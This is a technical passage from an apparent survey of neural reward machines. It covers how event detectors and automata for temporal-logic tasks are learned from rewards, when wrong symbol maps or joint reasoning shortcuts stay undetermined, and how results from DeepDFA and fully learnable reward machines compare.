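| a then b, never c or d | F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c ∧ G ¬d | 4 | 4 | a, b, e |

These are the eight tasks from the experiments of Umili and colleagues, and the hand counts match the ones they computed. The counts average 27.25 (reported as 27.3) for the four tasks without forbidden items and 6 for the other four.

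### Harmless merges and real confusions

Half of the 54 maps for Visit(a, b) leave $a$ and $b$ alone and only mix up $c$, $d$ and $e$. One of them labels all three as $c$. These mix-ups are harmless because the automaton reacts to $c$, $d$ and $e$ in the same way in every state, so its state is correct at every step. The other 27 maps swap $a$ and $b$, which leaves the reward right but the state wrong. As in the confusion between the pedestrian and the red light, the automaton records a visit to $a$ when the agent has visited $b$.

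Wrong event labels that are harmless in one task can cause errors in another. A detector that gives the gem the same label as empty cells works perfectly on tasks that don't involve the gem, but fails on a task that requires it.

Umili and colleagues take the drop from 27.3 to 6 as a sign that symbols become easier to learn as tasks become harder, but the breakdown only partly supports this. "a then b" allows 27 maps, all of them harmless, while Visit(a, b, c) allows 24, of which 20 misidentify a required item. Much of the drop comes from the forbidden items, which leave fewer irrelevant symbols to mix up, and swapping $a$ and $b$ remains possible in both Visit tasks with forbidden items. They also argue that 27 maps out of 3,125 is a low number, but each of these maps has the same loss as the identity, so the loss does not favor the correct one.

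If the environment gives a reward only on completion, the eight totals stay the same, so sparse rewards create no new unremovable shortcuts in these tasks. However, short sequences rule out fewer maps. With graded rewards, sequences of one and two steps cut the maps for Visit(a, b, c) from 3,125 to 24. With a reward only on completion, all 3,125 maps still pass, because every sequence of one or two steps earns 0 both before and after mapping. This fits the earlier result that the neural reward machine lost most of its advantage under sparse rewards.

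### Searching for unremovable shortcuts

Counting by hand is practical for short formulas with obvious symmetries. For an arbitrary automaton, the difficulty is that a map has to pass on infinitely many sequences. A brute-force method gets around this by relabelling the automaton with each map in turn and testing whether the result is equivalent to the original. Umili and colleagues propose a faster search that grows sequences one symbol at a time:

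1. Treat every map as a candidate, and give each candidate all the sequences of length one.
2. Run the automaton on each sequence and on its mapped version. If the rewards differ, discard the map. This is safe because a map that fails on a sequence also fails on every longer sequence that starts with it.
3. Extend the sequences of the surviving maps by one symbol, except where the extension can't reveal anything.
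4. Repeat until no sequence grows. The maps that remain are the unremovable shortcuts and the identity.

The exceptions in step 3 make the search finite. If both runs have reached an absorbing state, a state that no symbol leads out of, the rewards can't change any more, so the search doesn't extend the sequence. If a new symbol leaves both runs in their current states, the search skips it because the longer sequence would test nothing new.

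Suppose a map swaps $a$ and $b$ in Visit(a, b). After the sequence $a$, the run with the true labels is in the state "a visited" and the run with the swapped labels is in "b visited", and both have the same reward. Adding $b$ finishes the task in both runs, and "done" is absorbing. Adding any other symbol changes neither run. The map still passes after two rounds. The map that sends both items to $a$ passes the first round but fails on the sequence $a, b$, which completes the task only under the true labels.

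On tasks without forbidden items, the search took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 434.6 seconds for brute force. On tasks with forbidden items, it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 399.7. The slowest case was Visit(a, b, c), at about 1 second compared with 668.

The search as described can run forever on an automaton with a cycle. This doesn't happen in these tasks because their automata only move forward or stay where they are. But under the rule "whenever $a$ happens, $b$ must follow", $a$ moves the automaton to a waiting state and $b$ moves it back. The sequence $a, b, a, b, \ldots$ changes the state at every step, so the search would keep extending it. Recording which pairs of states the two runs have already reached would solve this, since an automaton with $|Q|$ states has at most $|Q|^2$ pairs.

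The number of maps is a harder problem, because the search starts from all of them and ten symbols already have ten billion. For networks that classify single inputs, Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss, which turns the test into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. They also mention a procedure by Takemura and colleagues that checks only whether the rules determine a unique map, without counting.

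### Combining tasks

If one detector serves several tasks, a wrong map remains possible only if it predicts every reward in all of them. Marconato and colleagues describe this as training on a single task that combines all the tasks' rules.

Visit(a, b) allows the swap of $a$ and $b$, but "a then b" doesn't. Training on both leaves 27 maps, all of which identify $a$ and $b$ correctly. The choice of tasks matters more than their number. Adding Visit(a, b, c) to Visit(a, b) cuts the number of maps from 54 to 8, but the swap of $a$ and $b$ is still one of them. Combining "a then b, and c" with Visit(a, d) leaves only the identity map, so two well-chosen tasks can be enough to identify all five symbols.

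The same thing happens in the survey's digit problem. If the network must report both the sum and whether the first digit is larger than the second, the two original examples rule out the wrong reading described earlier. But the network can still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend pairing the sum with the product instead, which determines the two digits except for their order.

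The most informative tasks are often the simplest. For example, the task F a only requires a visit to $a$, and it identifies $a$ completely because no other symbol finishes the task. A successful episode is almost a labelled example, since its last observation must show $a$.

### One detector for 10,000 instructions

Matteo Pannacci, Andrea Fanti, Elena Umili and Roberto Capobianco apply this idea on a large scale in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. They train one agent to follow many temporal-logic instructions, using the same detector for all of them. The reward is 1 when the agent completes the instruction, −1 when it makes completion impossible, and 0 otherwise.

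At each step, the system takes the detector's most likely symbol and rewrites the instruction to cover only what is left to do. For example, "reach the egg, then the pickaxe, then the door, and avoid the lava until then" loses its first part when the detector reports the egg. A separate network, pretrained on a simple symbolic exercise and then frozen, encodes the remaining instruction for the policy.

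To train the detector, the system loads the automaton for each recorded episode's instruction into a neural reward machine and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. All the automata share one detector. Translating formulas into automata during training is too slow, so Pannacci and colleagues prepared 10,000 automata in advance. They also discarded most episodes with no reward, keeping only those where the detector's symbols implied that the agent had completed or failed the instruction. In those episodes, the missing reward proves that at least one label was wrong.

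They tested the system in two worlds. The first is a 7×7 grid with five kinds of item, each on two cells. The items move in every episode. Pannacci and colleagues point out that in a fixed layout like the one in the 2024 experiments, the detector only has to recognise one image per symbol. The second is FlatWorld, a continuous plane with coloured circular zones. The instructions either combine sequences that the agent can pursue in parallel or add one thing to avoid throughout.

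The table gives the average total reward over five seeds with 1,000 test episodes each. The two comparison systems are an agent that has the true detector and the 2020 method by Kuo, Katz and Barbu, which also starts without a detector.

| World and instructions | Test | Learned detector | Kuo and colleagues | True detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, parallel sequences | as in training | 1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 |
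| | longer sequences | 0.999 | 0.430 | 0.999 |
| Grid, avoidance | as in training | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.992 |
| | longer sequences | 0.767 | −0.016 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, sequences | as in training | 0.999 | 0.903 | 0.999 |
| | longer sequences | 0.991 | 0.805 | 0.998 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | as in training | −0.008 | −0.012 | 0.002 |
| | longer sequences | −0.207 | −0.250 | −0.175 |

The agent with the learned detector did about as well as the one with the true detector in almost every test. The largest gap was in FlatWorld on tasks with two parallel sequences instead of one, where the agent with the learned detector scored 0.930 and the other scored 0.983. In the grid, "longer" means 15 steps per sequence, compared with at most five in training. For the avoidance instructions, it means five steps, compared with at most three in training.

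Pannacci and colleagues also measured the detector's accuracy, which converged in the grid within a million frames, about 5% of the training run. The detector learned faster on avoidance instructions, because a violation brings an immediate penalty, while the other instructions give a reward only on completion. In FlatWorld, its accuracy exceeded 95% even on the avoidance instructions. No agent learned to follow those instructions, not even the one with the true detector, so the difficulty there lay in learning the policy.

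Pannacci and colleagues credit the variety of tasks for the success with sparse rewards. The counting argument makes this plausible, since their rules for generating instructions allow one-item tasks such as "eventually the egg", and a few of those are enough to determine the event labels. But they didn't vary the number of tasks. Their system also differs from the 2024 system in its learning algorithm and in how it selects episodes for the detector, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from the variety.

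The method replaces progress reports with judgments of whether each whole instruction succeeded. Outside a simulator, a person would have to make these judgments for thousands of different instructions, and labelling a small number of images might take less work.

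## Learning the detector and the automaton together by gradient descent

All the detectors described so far learned from a correct automaton. In a neural reward machine, that automaton is a set of matrices with fixed entries, but gradient descent could adjust the entries along with the detector's weights. Umili and colleagues listed this as a possible use of their model in 2024 but tested only the version with a known automaton. Dewidar and Umili built a version that learns both in 2025 and called it the Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machine.

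### Matrices that training can change

The designer chooses a number of symbols and a number of machine states. For each symbol $i$, the model has a table of scores $\Theta_i$, with a row for each current machine state and a column for each next one. Another table, $\Theta_R$, scores every reward value in every machine state. The scores can be any real numbers, and a softmax over each row turns them into probabilities:

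$$M_i = \text{softmax}(\Theta_i/\tau), \qquad M_R = \text{softmax}(\Theta_R/\tau), \qquad \tilde p_t = \text{softmax}(L_\theta(s_t)/\tau)$$

Here $L_\theta$ returns the detector's raw scores. The model then computes machine-state and reward probabilities as before. With 5 symbols, the transition tables hold $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$ scores for 5 machine states and 4,500 for 30.

The temperature $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing the scores by a small $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between them. A row with scores 2, 1 and 0 becomes the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $\tau = 1$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the first entry is above 0.9999. When every row has a single entry close to 1, the model behaves like an ordinary automaton. Dewidar and Umili also apply the temperature to the detector to push it towards one symbol per observation.

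### Learning the automaton from known symbols

In 2024, Umili and colleagues tested whether gradient descent on such matrices finds a real automaton when there is no detector to learn. They used an earlier model, also called DeepDFA, and trained it on strings of known symbols, with each string labeled by whether the target automaton accepts it. Because the symbols are known, each one selects its own transition matrix, and the model doesn't have to average over the matrices. The loss compares the label with the predicted probability of acceptance after the last symbol.

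Umili and colleagues start the temperature at 1 and multiply it by 0.999 after each pass through the data, which they call annealing. They warn that starting with a low temperature can prevent the model from learning, and that training an ordinary soft model and rounding it at the end can produce an automaton that behaves differently from the model. After training, they evaluate the matrices at a temperature of $10^{-5}$, which in effect replaces the largest entry in each row with 1 and the others with 0.

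The resulting automaton usually has too many states, so Hopcroft's algorithm is used to shrink it. The algorithm first groups the states by output, then splits any group whose members move to different groups on the same symbol. When no group splits any further, the states within each group give the same outputs on any later sequence of symbols, so they can be merged.

On the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small languages over two symbols, DeepDFA recovered automata with 100% test accuracy and the right number of states every time. It did so even with 1% of the training labels flipped. Random automata with 10 to 30 states were harder:

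| Target states | Symbols | Test accuracy, clean labels | States found | Test accuracy, 1% wrong labels | States found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 8.0 | 93.6% | 11.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 10.6 | 95.1% | 37.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 100% | 14.0 | 99.6% | 14.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9% | 18.7 | 96.0% | 34.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 22.6 | 99.6% | 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | 28.0 | 98.7% | 55.1 |

Some of the random automata contained redundant states, so a count below the target isn't an error. An exact search program, DFA-inductor, found about the same sizes for the targets it could handle (7.8, 10, 14 and 18.4 states). It ran out of memory on the 30-state targets, and on all the random targets once some labels were wrong. The clean columns average the best five of ten runs, while the noisy ones average all ten, so noise accounts for only part of the difference between them. Still, a few wrong labels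 can make the learned automaton several times too large while its accuracy stays above 90%.

These scores are for the rounded automaton, tested on strings three times as long as the longest training strings. An automaton that had only memorised short strings would fail this test.

The softmax with temperature seems to matter. Grachev and colleagues had earlier trained a similar network without it, and their method finished within two hours only on the smallest of the clean random automata.

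Gradient descent also needs a model with more states than the target automaton. For a random target with 20 states and three symbols, Umili and colleagues varied the number of states in the model from 10 to 120. They got the best results with 70 or more, at least 3.5 times the number in the target. The extra states did no harm, because minimisation brought the count back close to 20.

### When the symbols are unknown too

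The matrices and the detector each learn through the other. Let $g_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the state vector $\tilde q_t$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \tilde p_t[i]} = (\tilde q_{t-1} M_i) \cdot g_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_i[q, q']} = \sum_t \tilde p_t[i]\; \tilde q_{t-1}[q]\; g_t[q']$$

The detector's probabilities must add up to 1, so they change only when the loss derivatives for different symbols differ. If two symbols have the same transition matrix, their derivatives are equal and the loss doesn't push the detector toward either one. An entry of $M_i$ for a transition out of machine state $q$ gets a gradient only from steps where the detector gives symbol $i$ some probability and the model gives $q$ some probability. A transition out of a late stage of the task therefore gets very little signal until the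 agent reaches that stage and the model gives it enough probability.

In the two-state example, the detector gives $a$ a probability of 0.7 at step 1, and the real reward is 0. With the correct automaton, the derivative for that step alone is $1/(1-0.7) \approx 3.33$, so gradient descent strongly lowers the probability of $a$. Now suppose the automaton is unknown and both symbols move the machine to "done" with probability 0.5. The model predicts 0.5 whatever the detector outputs, and the derivative is 0. If training has raised the probability of moving to "done" to 0.6 for $a$ and lowered it to 0.4 for $b$, the prediction is $0.6 \cdot 0.7 + 0.4 \cdot 0.3 = 0.54$, and the derivative is $0.2/0.46 \approx 0.43$, about an eighth of its size with the known automaton. If training had instead lowered it for $a$ and raised it for $b$, the derivative would be negative, and $a$ would start to become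 the symbol that does nothing.

DeepDFA's noise experiments offer limited reassurance here. In one, Umili and colleagues added random noise to the symbols in the training strings, and DeepDFA's accuracy fell more gradually than that of DFA-inductor, which had to round each noisy symbol to the nearest real one. But random noise tends to average out over many strings, whereas a bad detector makes the same mistake every time the agent stands on the same cell, and the matrices can adapt to that mistake instead of correcting it.

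### One training cycle

Training alternates between the fully learnable model and the policy, as it does when the automaton is known. The agent plays some episodes, the system fits the model to the recorded rewards, and the policy continues learning from the observations and the updated state vectors. In the fitting step, gradient descent now updates the transition and reward scores as well as the detector's weights.

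With a known automaton, each position in the state vector has a fixed meaning, such as "pickaxe visited", even while the detector's probabilities are still wrong. In the fully learnable version, the positions have no fixed meaning, so an update can change which part of the task the third machine state stands for, and the policy then has to relearn how to use that state.

### The eight tasks

Dewidar and Umili say they replicated the 2024 experiments, using the same eight formulas and the same grid world, observed as positions or images. They gave the model 5 symbols and either 5 or 30 machine states, held the temperature at 0.5 and ran each method five times per task. They compared it with an A2C agent whose memory was a two-layer LSTM with 50 hidden units per layer and five outputs.

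The results are plots of reward during training. The fully learnable model generally earned more than the LSTM agent, and the gap was largest on the tasks with forbidden items. Dewidar and Umili attribute this to the immediate penalty for entering a forbidden cell. The curves looked similar for positions and images, and for 5 and 30 states.

The explanation for the forbidden items is plausible, but it makes these tasks a weak test of the automaton. Avoiding a forbidden cell takes no memory, because the cell is forbidden at every stage of the task. An agent could gain a lot by recognising such cells and still track its progress poorly.

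The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the automaton's structure from the effect of learning to predict rewards. Dewidar and Umili credit the structure with giving the agent a helpful bias, but their model also learns to predict every reward. They describe the LSTM only as part of the A2C agent, so it presumably had no such objective. Training the LSTM to predict rewards as well would have shown how much of the gain comes from the automaton. They also left out the neural reward machine with a known automaton, which would have shown how much the agent loses by having to learn the automaton.

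### Five symbols and five states

A hand count from the formulas gives the smallest automaton for each task and the number of symbols that the automaton treats differently from one another:

| Task | Machine states needed | Symbols needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visit(a, b) | 4 | 3 |
| Visit(a, b, c) | 8 | 4 |
| a then b | 3 | 3 |
| a then b, and c | 6 | 4 |
| Visit(a, b), never c | 5 | 4 |
| Visit(a, b), never c or d | 5 | 4 |
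| a then b, never c | 4 | 4 |
| a then b, never c or d | 4 | 4 |

The grid world has five symbols, but no task needs all of them, so having the true number probably helped less than it might seem. A slightly high guess would also have left the model with spare symbols, and it can always use two symbols with matching matrices for one kind of event. Guessing too low is worse, because with three symbols, six of the eight tasks would lose a distinction that affects the reward. Dewidar and Umili leave wrong guesses to future work. DeepDFA's results show that extra states are harmless, but not whether extra symbols are, because its symbols were always given.

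Two of the tasks need more than five machine states, so a five-state automaton must mispredict some of their rewards regardless of the detector. Yet Dewidar and Umili found that the number of states made little difference to the agent's reward.

One possible reason is that the agent didn't need the full automaton. If it always starts in the same place and the items never move, it can collect all the required items along one route that never crosses itself, so its position alone determines the next move. Another possible reason is that a soft machine can store more than a hard one with the same number of states. Suppose symbol $a$ moves the machine from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise leaves it in state 1. After one, two and three visits to $a$, the probability of state 1 is 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. A policy that reads these numbers can count the visits, which no hard two-state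 automaton can do. Rounding the transition matrix destroys the count, because the machine then never leaves state 1.

Thirty states is nearly four times the eight that the largest task needs, so it fits the 2024 advice to leave plenty of room.

### What else the model had in advance

The number of symbols was not the only help the model had, despite the claim that it needs no prior knowledge.

The reward matrix needs a column for each possible reward value. The method assumes the learner can find these values by interacting with the environment, but a rare value, such as the reward for finishing a hard task, may not turn up before training starts. The model also assumes that exactly one symbol is true at each step, as in the grid world.

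The rewards may help the learner more than anything else it receives. Dewidar and Umili don't state how they computed them, but the 2024 experiments that they replicated used graded rewards. If they did the same, the learner received rewards that can be computed only from the formula and the event labels, though it was given neither. When Umili and colleagues tried sparse rewards in 2026 with the automaton already known, the neural reward machine barely beat the LSTM agent on tasks without forbidden items. Learning from sparse rewards is unlikely to be easier when the automaton must be learned too.

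### Reading the result as an automaton

Dewidar and Umili argue that their method is far more explainable than a recurrent network because automata are finite and compact. The claim depends on whether the trained matrices are close to an automaton, and they report neither a recovered automaton nor the detector's accuracy. The temperature and the number of states give some indication of whether the claim holds.

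The table shows the probability of the favourite next state when its score leads every other score in the row by a given amount:

| Lead in score | Machine states | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Small probabilities on the less likely transitions add up over an episode. If the most likely transition has probability 0.93 at each step, the chance of taking it 30 times in a row is about 12%. At 0.99, it is about 74%. The vector that the policy receives could therefore be spread over many states even when every row clearly favours one transition.

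A fixed temperature of 0.5 does not prevent this. Dividing the scores by 0.5 is the same as doubling them, so the model could reach the same matrices at a temperature of 1 with larger scores. The setting makes the starting probabilities sharper and the early updates larger, but only the data can push a row all the way to a single choice. Umili and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the temperature must be lowered when the machine is learned from data, but Dewidar and Umili don't describe lowering it.

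Annealing may matter less than this suggests, though. DeepDFA trained for at most 200 passes, and $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, so its temperature never fell below about 0.82. Umili and colleagues saw the soft and rounded models reach the same accuracy at a temperature of around 0.8. Most of the sharpness must have come from the scores growing during training, probably because the labels were deterministic and the strings were long, so any probability that leaked to the wrong states led to wrong predictions by the end of a string. The same pressure should act on the fully learnable model when it has enough states. When it has too few, as with 5 states in the three-item task, a soft mixture can predict the rewards better than any hard automaton of that size, so training can favor soft rows.

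DeepDFA included a final check that the 2025 experiments lacked. For the fully learnable model, this check would be to round both the matrices and the detector, minimise the automaton, and measure how well it predicts the rewards of new, longer episodes. Without minimisation, a 30-state machine over five symbols has 150 transitions to inspect, compared with 40 for the eight-state machine that the three-item task needs. If the rounded machine predicted the rewards much worse than the soft one, then even if the automaton were easy to read, it would be a misleading account of the agent's memory.

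Two 2026 papers from the same research group keep the automaton fixed. The 2026 version of *DeepDFA* calls learned automata promising and lists learning temporal rules from raw sequences as future work. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* gives the learner an automaton for every instruction. Its method of sharing one detector across many tasks could also help when the automata are unknown, if each task had its own trainable matrices.

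## What stays undetermined when symbols and automaton are both free

When training can change both the detector and the automaton, a wrong detector no longer has to fit a fixed automaton and can be paired with any automaton that makes up for its mistakes. Some of this ambiguity comes from thin data, and some would remain with any amount of data. The two are easier to tell apart if we start with an ideal case, in which the rewards are noise-free and the learner has seen every possible sequence of raw observations with the reward at every step.

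### The smallest machine for complete data

Treat every raw observation as a letter of its own, so that the machine needs no detector yet. In the map version of the grid world, the letters are positions such as (1, 1). Let $\rho(h)$ be the reward at the end of a history $h$. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation, including the empty one, ever brings different rewards after them:

$$h \sim h' \iff \rho(hw) = \rho(h'w) \text{ for every sequence } w$$

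This is the Nerode relation. Mens and Maler (2015), in *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets*, point out that it defines a state purely by observable behaviour, and that all algorithms for learning automata from examples build on it. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a standard result of automata theory, turns the relation into a machine:

1. Make one machine state for each class of equivalent histories. The initial state is the class of the empty history, and the reward in each state is the reward that all histories in the class share.
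2. From the class of $h$, the letter $o$ leads to the class of $ho$. Any other member of the class gives the same answer. If $h \sim h'$, then $ho \sim h'o$, because a continuation of $ho$ is just a continuation of $h$ that starts with $o$.
3. Take any other machine that predicts every reward. Two histories that bring it to the same state earn the same rewards from then on, so they are equivalent. Each of its reachable states therefore belongs to a single class, and it needs at least as many states as there are classes.
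4. If it has exactly that many, its states and the classes pair off one to one, with the same start, moves and rewards. The two machines differ only in the names of their states.

The number of classes is finite for any reward that a reward machine can express.

The symbols follow from the machine. For each observation, list where it sends the machine from every state. With the layout of the earlier episode and the task "pickaxe, then door", the lists are the columns of this table:

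| Current state | (1, 1), pickaxe | (1, 3), door | (3, 3), lava | (0, 1), empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | pickaxe visited | start | start | start |
| pickaxe visited | pickaxe visited | done | pickaxe visited | pickaxe visited |
| done | done | done | done | done |

Two observations can share a symbol exactly when their columns are identical. If the columns differ, then after some history the two observations lead to different classes, so some continuation earns different rewards, and no automaton can predict both rewards from a shared symbol. If the columns are identical, an automaton can still predict every reward after the two observations are merged. The smallest alphabet therefore has one symbol for each distinct column (three in the table), and with that alphabet the detector is unique except for the names of the symbols.

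Both parts of this argument are standard, but applying them together to event detectors is an inference from automata theory, not a result from the papers on reward machines.

Renaming states and symbols is enough on its own to produce many solutions that look different. The initial state is fixed, so a solution with $|Q|$ states and $|P|$ symbols has $(|Q|-1)! \times |P|!$ versions. Visit(a, b), with four states and three symbols, has $3! \times 3! = 36$. Any method that lists all solutions will return these copies, as Shehab and colleagues' method did when it found 12 solutions in one case and 36 in another.

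As with a known automaton, graded rewards make no difference once the data are complete. If Visit(a, b) gives a reward only on completion, an agent that goes to $b$ is still rewarded if it has already visited $a$ but not if it has visited nothing, so the four states stay distinct.

### Which events get a symbol

A pit and a lava cell that both end the task with the same penalty have the same column, so they get one symbol. In a task that doesn't involve the gem, the gem has the same column as an empty cell, so it gets no symbol of its own and is grouped with the observations that change nothing. No reward-based method can distinguish the gem from an empty cell on that task, because the difference doesn't affect the rewards.

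With a fixed automaton, swapping $a$ and $b$ in Visit(a, b) was an error because the symbols came with names. When the automaton is learned too, the symbols have no names until a person supplies them, so the swap is only a renaming and no longer an error. All 54 maps counted earlier for that task reduce to one division of the alphabet into $a$, $b$ and everything else. In the driving example, however, a red light and a pedestrian become a single symbol that means "stop", and renaming cannot separate them.

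More tasks can split observations that share a symbol, as they did when the automaton was known, because two observations keep a common symbol only if their columns agree in every task's automaton. For example, one task that allows the agent to cross the pit but not the lava is enough to give the pit and the lava different symbols.

For two letters to be merged, their columns must agree in every state, which is hard to check. Mens and Maler give the example of a small language over the letters 1 to 5. At the start, the letters 3 and 4 both give words outside the language. After a 1, the letter 3 gives a word in the language and 4 doesn't. A learner that compared the two letters only at the start would wrongly merge them.

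### Automata that learn classes of letters

Computer scientists have studied the closely related problem of learning an automaton whose alphabet is too large to list. For small alphabets, the usual algorithm is Angluin's L*, in which the learner asks a teacher whether particular words belong to the target language. It can also propose an automaton, and the teacher gives a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. The learner records the answers in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation it has tried. It treats histories with matching rows as the same state, which is the Nerode relation restricted to a finite list of continuations.

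L* has to try every letter from every state. Mens and Maler's version instead labels each transition with a set of letters, such as an interval of numbers, and tests only a few letters from each set. A counterexample may then reveal a new state, as in L*, or only a misplaced boundary between two intervals. Each state divides the letters in its own way. These divisions can be combined into one alphabet for the whole machine by giving two letters the same symbol only if no state separates them. *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata Over Rational Numbers* (Hagedorn, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) extends L* to conditions on rational numbers.

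*Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (Irie, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) has the nearest match to a reward machine. Its automata can output many different values, as a reward machine does, whereas most earlier algorithms could only accept or reject. Irie and colleagues prove that a finite set of "essential" letters is enough to learn all the outputs. Their algorithm learns an ordinary machine over its current guess at that set, generalises each letter to a condition such as an interval, and adds letters when the teacher returns a counterexample. It ends with the smallest machine. They contrast this with an older method by Aarts and colleagues, in which a person presumably has to write the letter classes by hand, much like an event detector.

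Letter classes and states can be learned together with a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on the teacher and on a simple family of conditions to choose from. An agent in a grid cannot test what happens when it stands on (0, 1) and then on (3, 3), because it moves one cell at a time. There is also no family of conditions on 12,288 pixel values that is as simple as intervals and includes "the agent is at the door".

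### Orders that never occur

In principle, the learner needs only finitely many sequences. Two machines with $m$ and $n$ states that disagree anywhere disagree on some sequence of at most $m + n - 1$ steps, because when Hopcroft's algorithm runs on the states of both machines together, each round of splitting adds at least one group, and there can be at most $m + n$ groups. For two machines with four states each, seven steps are enough. But with the 16 cells of a 4×4 grid as letters, there are about 268 million sequences of seven steps, and a walking agent can produce only a small fraction of them.

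Suppose the agent has never reached $b$ without visiting $a$ first, and the reward is 1 once the task is complete and 0 before that. Three different tasks fit the record:

| Sequence | "a then b" | Both, in any order | Only b | In the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| b, a | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The machine for "a then b" needs three states, "both, in any order" needs four, and "only b" needs two. A learner that prefers the fewest states therefore picks "only b" and learns no symbol for $a$. Graded rewards rule out "only b" because the reward rises at $a$, but the other two machines still fit equally well, and the learner picks "a then b" whether or not the order matters. Preferring fewer states can also go wrong on a benchmark, as when Hyde and Santos's search solved an office task with too few states.

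Exploring longer sometimes helps. But if $a$ lies in the only corridor that leads to $b$, the agent can never reach $b$ first on that map. A mistake about that case has no effect until someone moves $a$. An agent that learns from its own episodes can also create this gap in the data, because once its policy settles on a route that works, new episodes mostly repeat it.

### Progress that shows in the observation

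In Umili and colleagues' grid world, the image looks the same whether or not the agent has visited an item. If the pickaxe instead disappeared when the agent collected it, and the task were "pickaxe, then door", two solutions would predict every reward.

In the intended solution, the detector reports the pickaxe and the door, and the automaton remembers that the agent has been to the pickaxe. In the other, the detector outputs one symbol for "at the door, with no pickaxe in the picture" and a second symbol for everything else. The automaton moves to "done" on the first symbol and stays in its current state on the second. It doesn't need to remember the pickaxe, because the detector can tell from the picture whether the agent has been to it.

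Only a sequence in which the pickaxe reappears could distinguish the two solutions, and no such sequence exists. The alternative also has two states and two symbols instead of three of each, so a learner that prefers small solutions is more likely to choose it. It is a good basis for a policy, but a reader can learn almost nothing about the task from its automaton, because the order of the two visits is hidden in the definition of a symbol.

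This situation is probably common outside specially built test worlds. A camera pointed at a table shows which blocks are already stacked, as in the videos Baert and colleagues used. Many reinforcement learning agents also receive their last few frames as a single observation, and a visible clock or step counter can let a flexible network memorise when rewards arrive. A designer can prevent some of this by limiting the detector's input, for example to the agent's position, but has to know in advance which parts of the observation reveal progress.

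### Spare symbols and spare states

The extra states that help gradient descent also add solutions. For example, the machine for "pickaxe, then door" could have two copies of the state "pickaxe visited", with the gem moving it from the first copy to the second and the lava moving it back. The future rewards are the same from both copies, so every prediction is still right. A person who read this machine would wrongly conclude that the gem and the lava matter to the task.

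Two operations remove this clutter without any new data. The first minimises the automaton, which merges the two copies. The second merges symbols whose columns are now the same. The order matters because the gem and the lava have different columns until the copies merge. If the learned pair predicts every reward on every sequence, the result is the unique smallest pair.

Marconato and colleagues say that the work on fully learnable reward machines includes an algorithm that minimises states and symbols together by detecting shortcuts, and they describe the result as much more compact. However, Dewidar and Umili reported no recovered automaton for their grid-world tasks.

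Minimising the automaton preserves its behaviour on untried sequences, so it doesn't make up for missing data. Spare symbols and states can make the problem worse. A detector can use an extra symbol to single out one cell where a misleading reward happened to occur, and the automaton can use an extra state to record the exception. With DeepDFA, for example, getting 1% of the labels wrong sometimes tripled the number of states.

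### Joint reasoning shortcuts

The most developed theory of these failures concerns classifiers. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies models with two learned parts. A concept extractor turns an input, such as an image, into a few discrete concepts, and an inference layer turns the concepts into a label. The extractor corresponds to an event detector, and the inference layer corresponds to an automaton without memory.

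They describe the extractor by a map $\alpha$ from true concepts to learned ones, and the inference layer by a map $\beta$ from learned concepts to labels. The true rule is $\beta^*$. A pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ has the intended semantics if

$$\alpha = \psi \circ P_\pi, \qquad \beta = \beta^* \circ P_\pi^{-1} \circ \psi^{-1}$$

Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ renames the values of each one. The extractor may use its own names and order, as long as the inference layer undoes them before applying the true rule. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of extractor and inference layer that fits the training data perfectly but doesn't have this form. In such a pair, the extractor, the learned rule, or both may be wrong.

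In their example, a model sees two handwritten digits and has to tell whether the sum is odd. The training pairs are all (even, even), (odd, odd) or (odd, even). A model can read each digit as 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and then subtract the second from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which is correct for all the training pairs. For an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

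The two errors have different causes. The subtraction fits only because one order never occurs in the training data, just as "a then b" fits when $b$ never comes first. Reading the digits as even or odd would fit even if the data included every pair, because the labels never distinguish a 3 from a 7. By the column test, an automaton that reads digits one at a time and tracks the parity of the sum has exactly two symbols, so merging all the odd digits is the best answer that the labels support. This merging counts as a shortcut because the intended vocabulary has ten digits. Likewise, merging pit and lava is a joint shortcut if the designer wanted two symbols, but it is the correct smallest solution if the designer only wanted to predict the rewards.

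### Counting the wrong pairs

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the number of joint shortcuts in which both maps are deterministic is

$$\sum_{(\alpha, \beta)} \mathbf{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \in D\big\} - C$$

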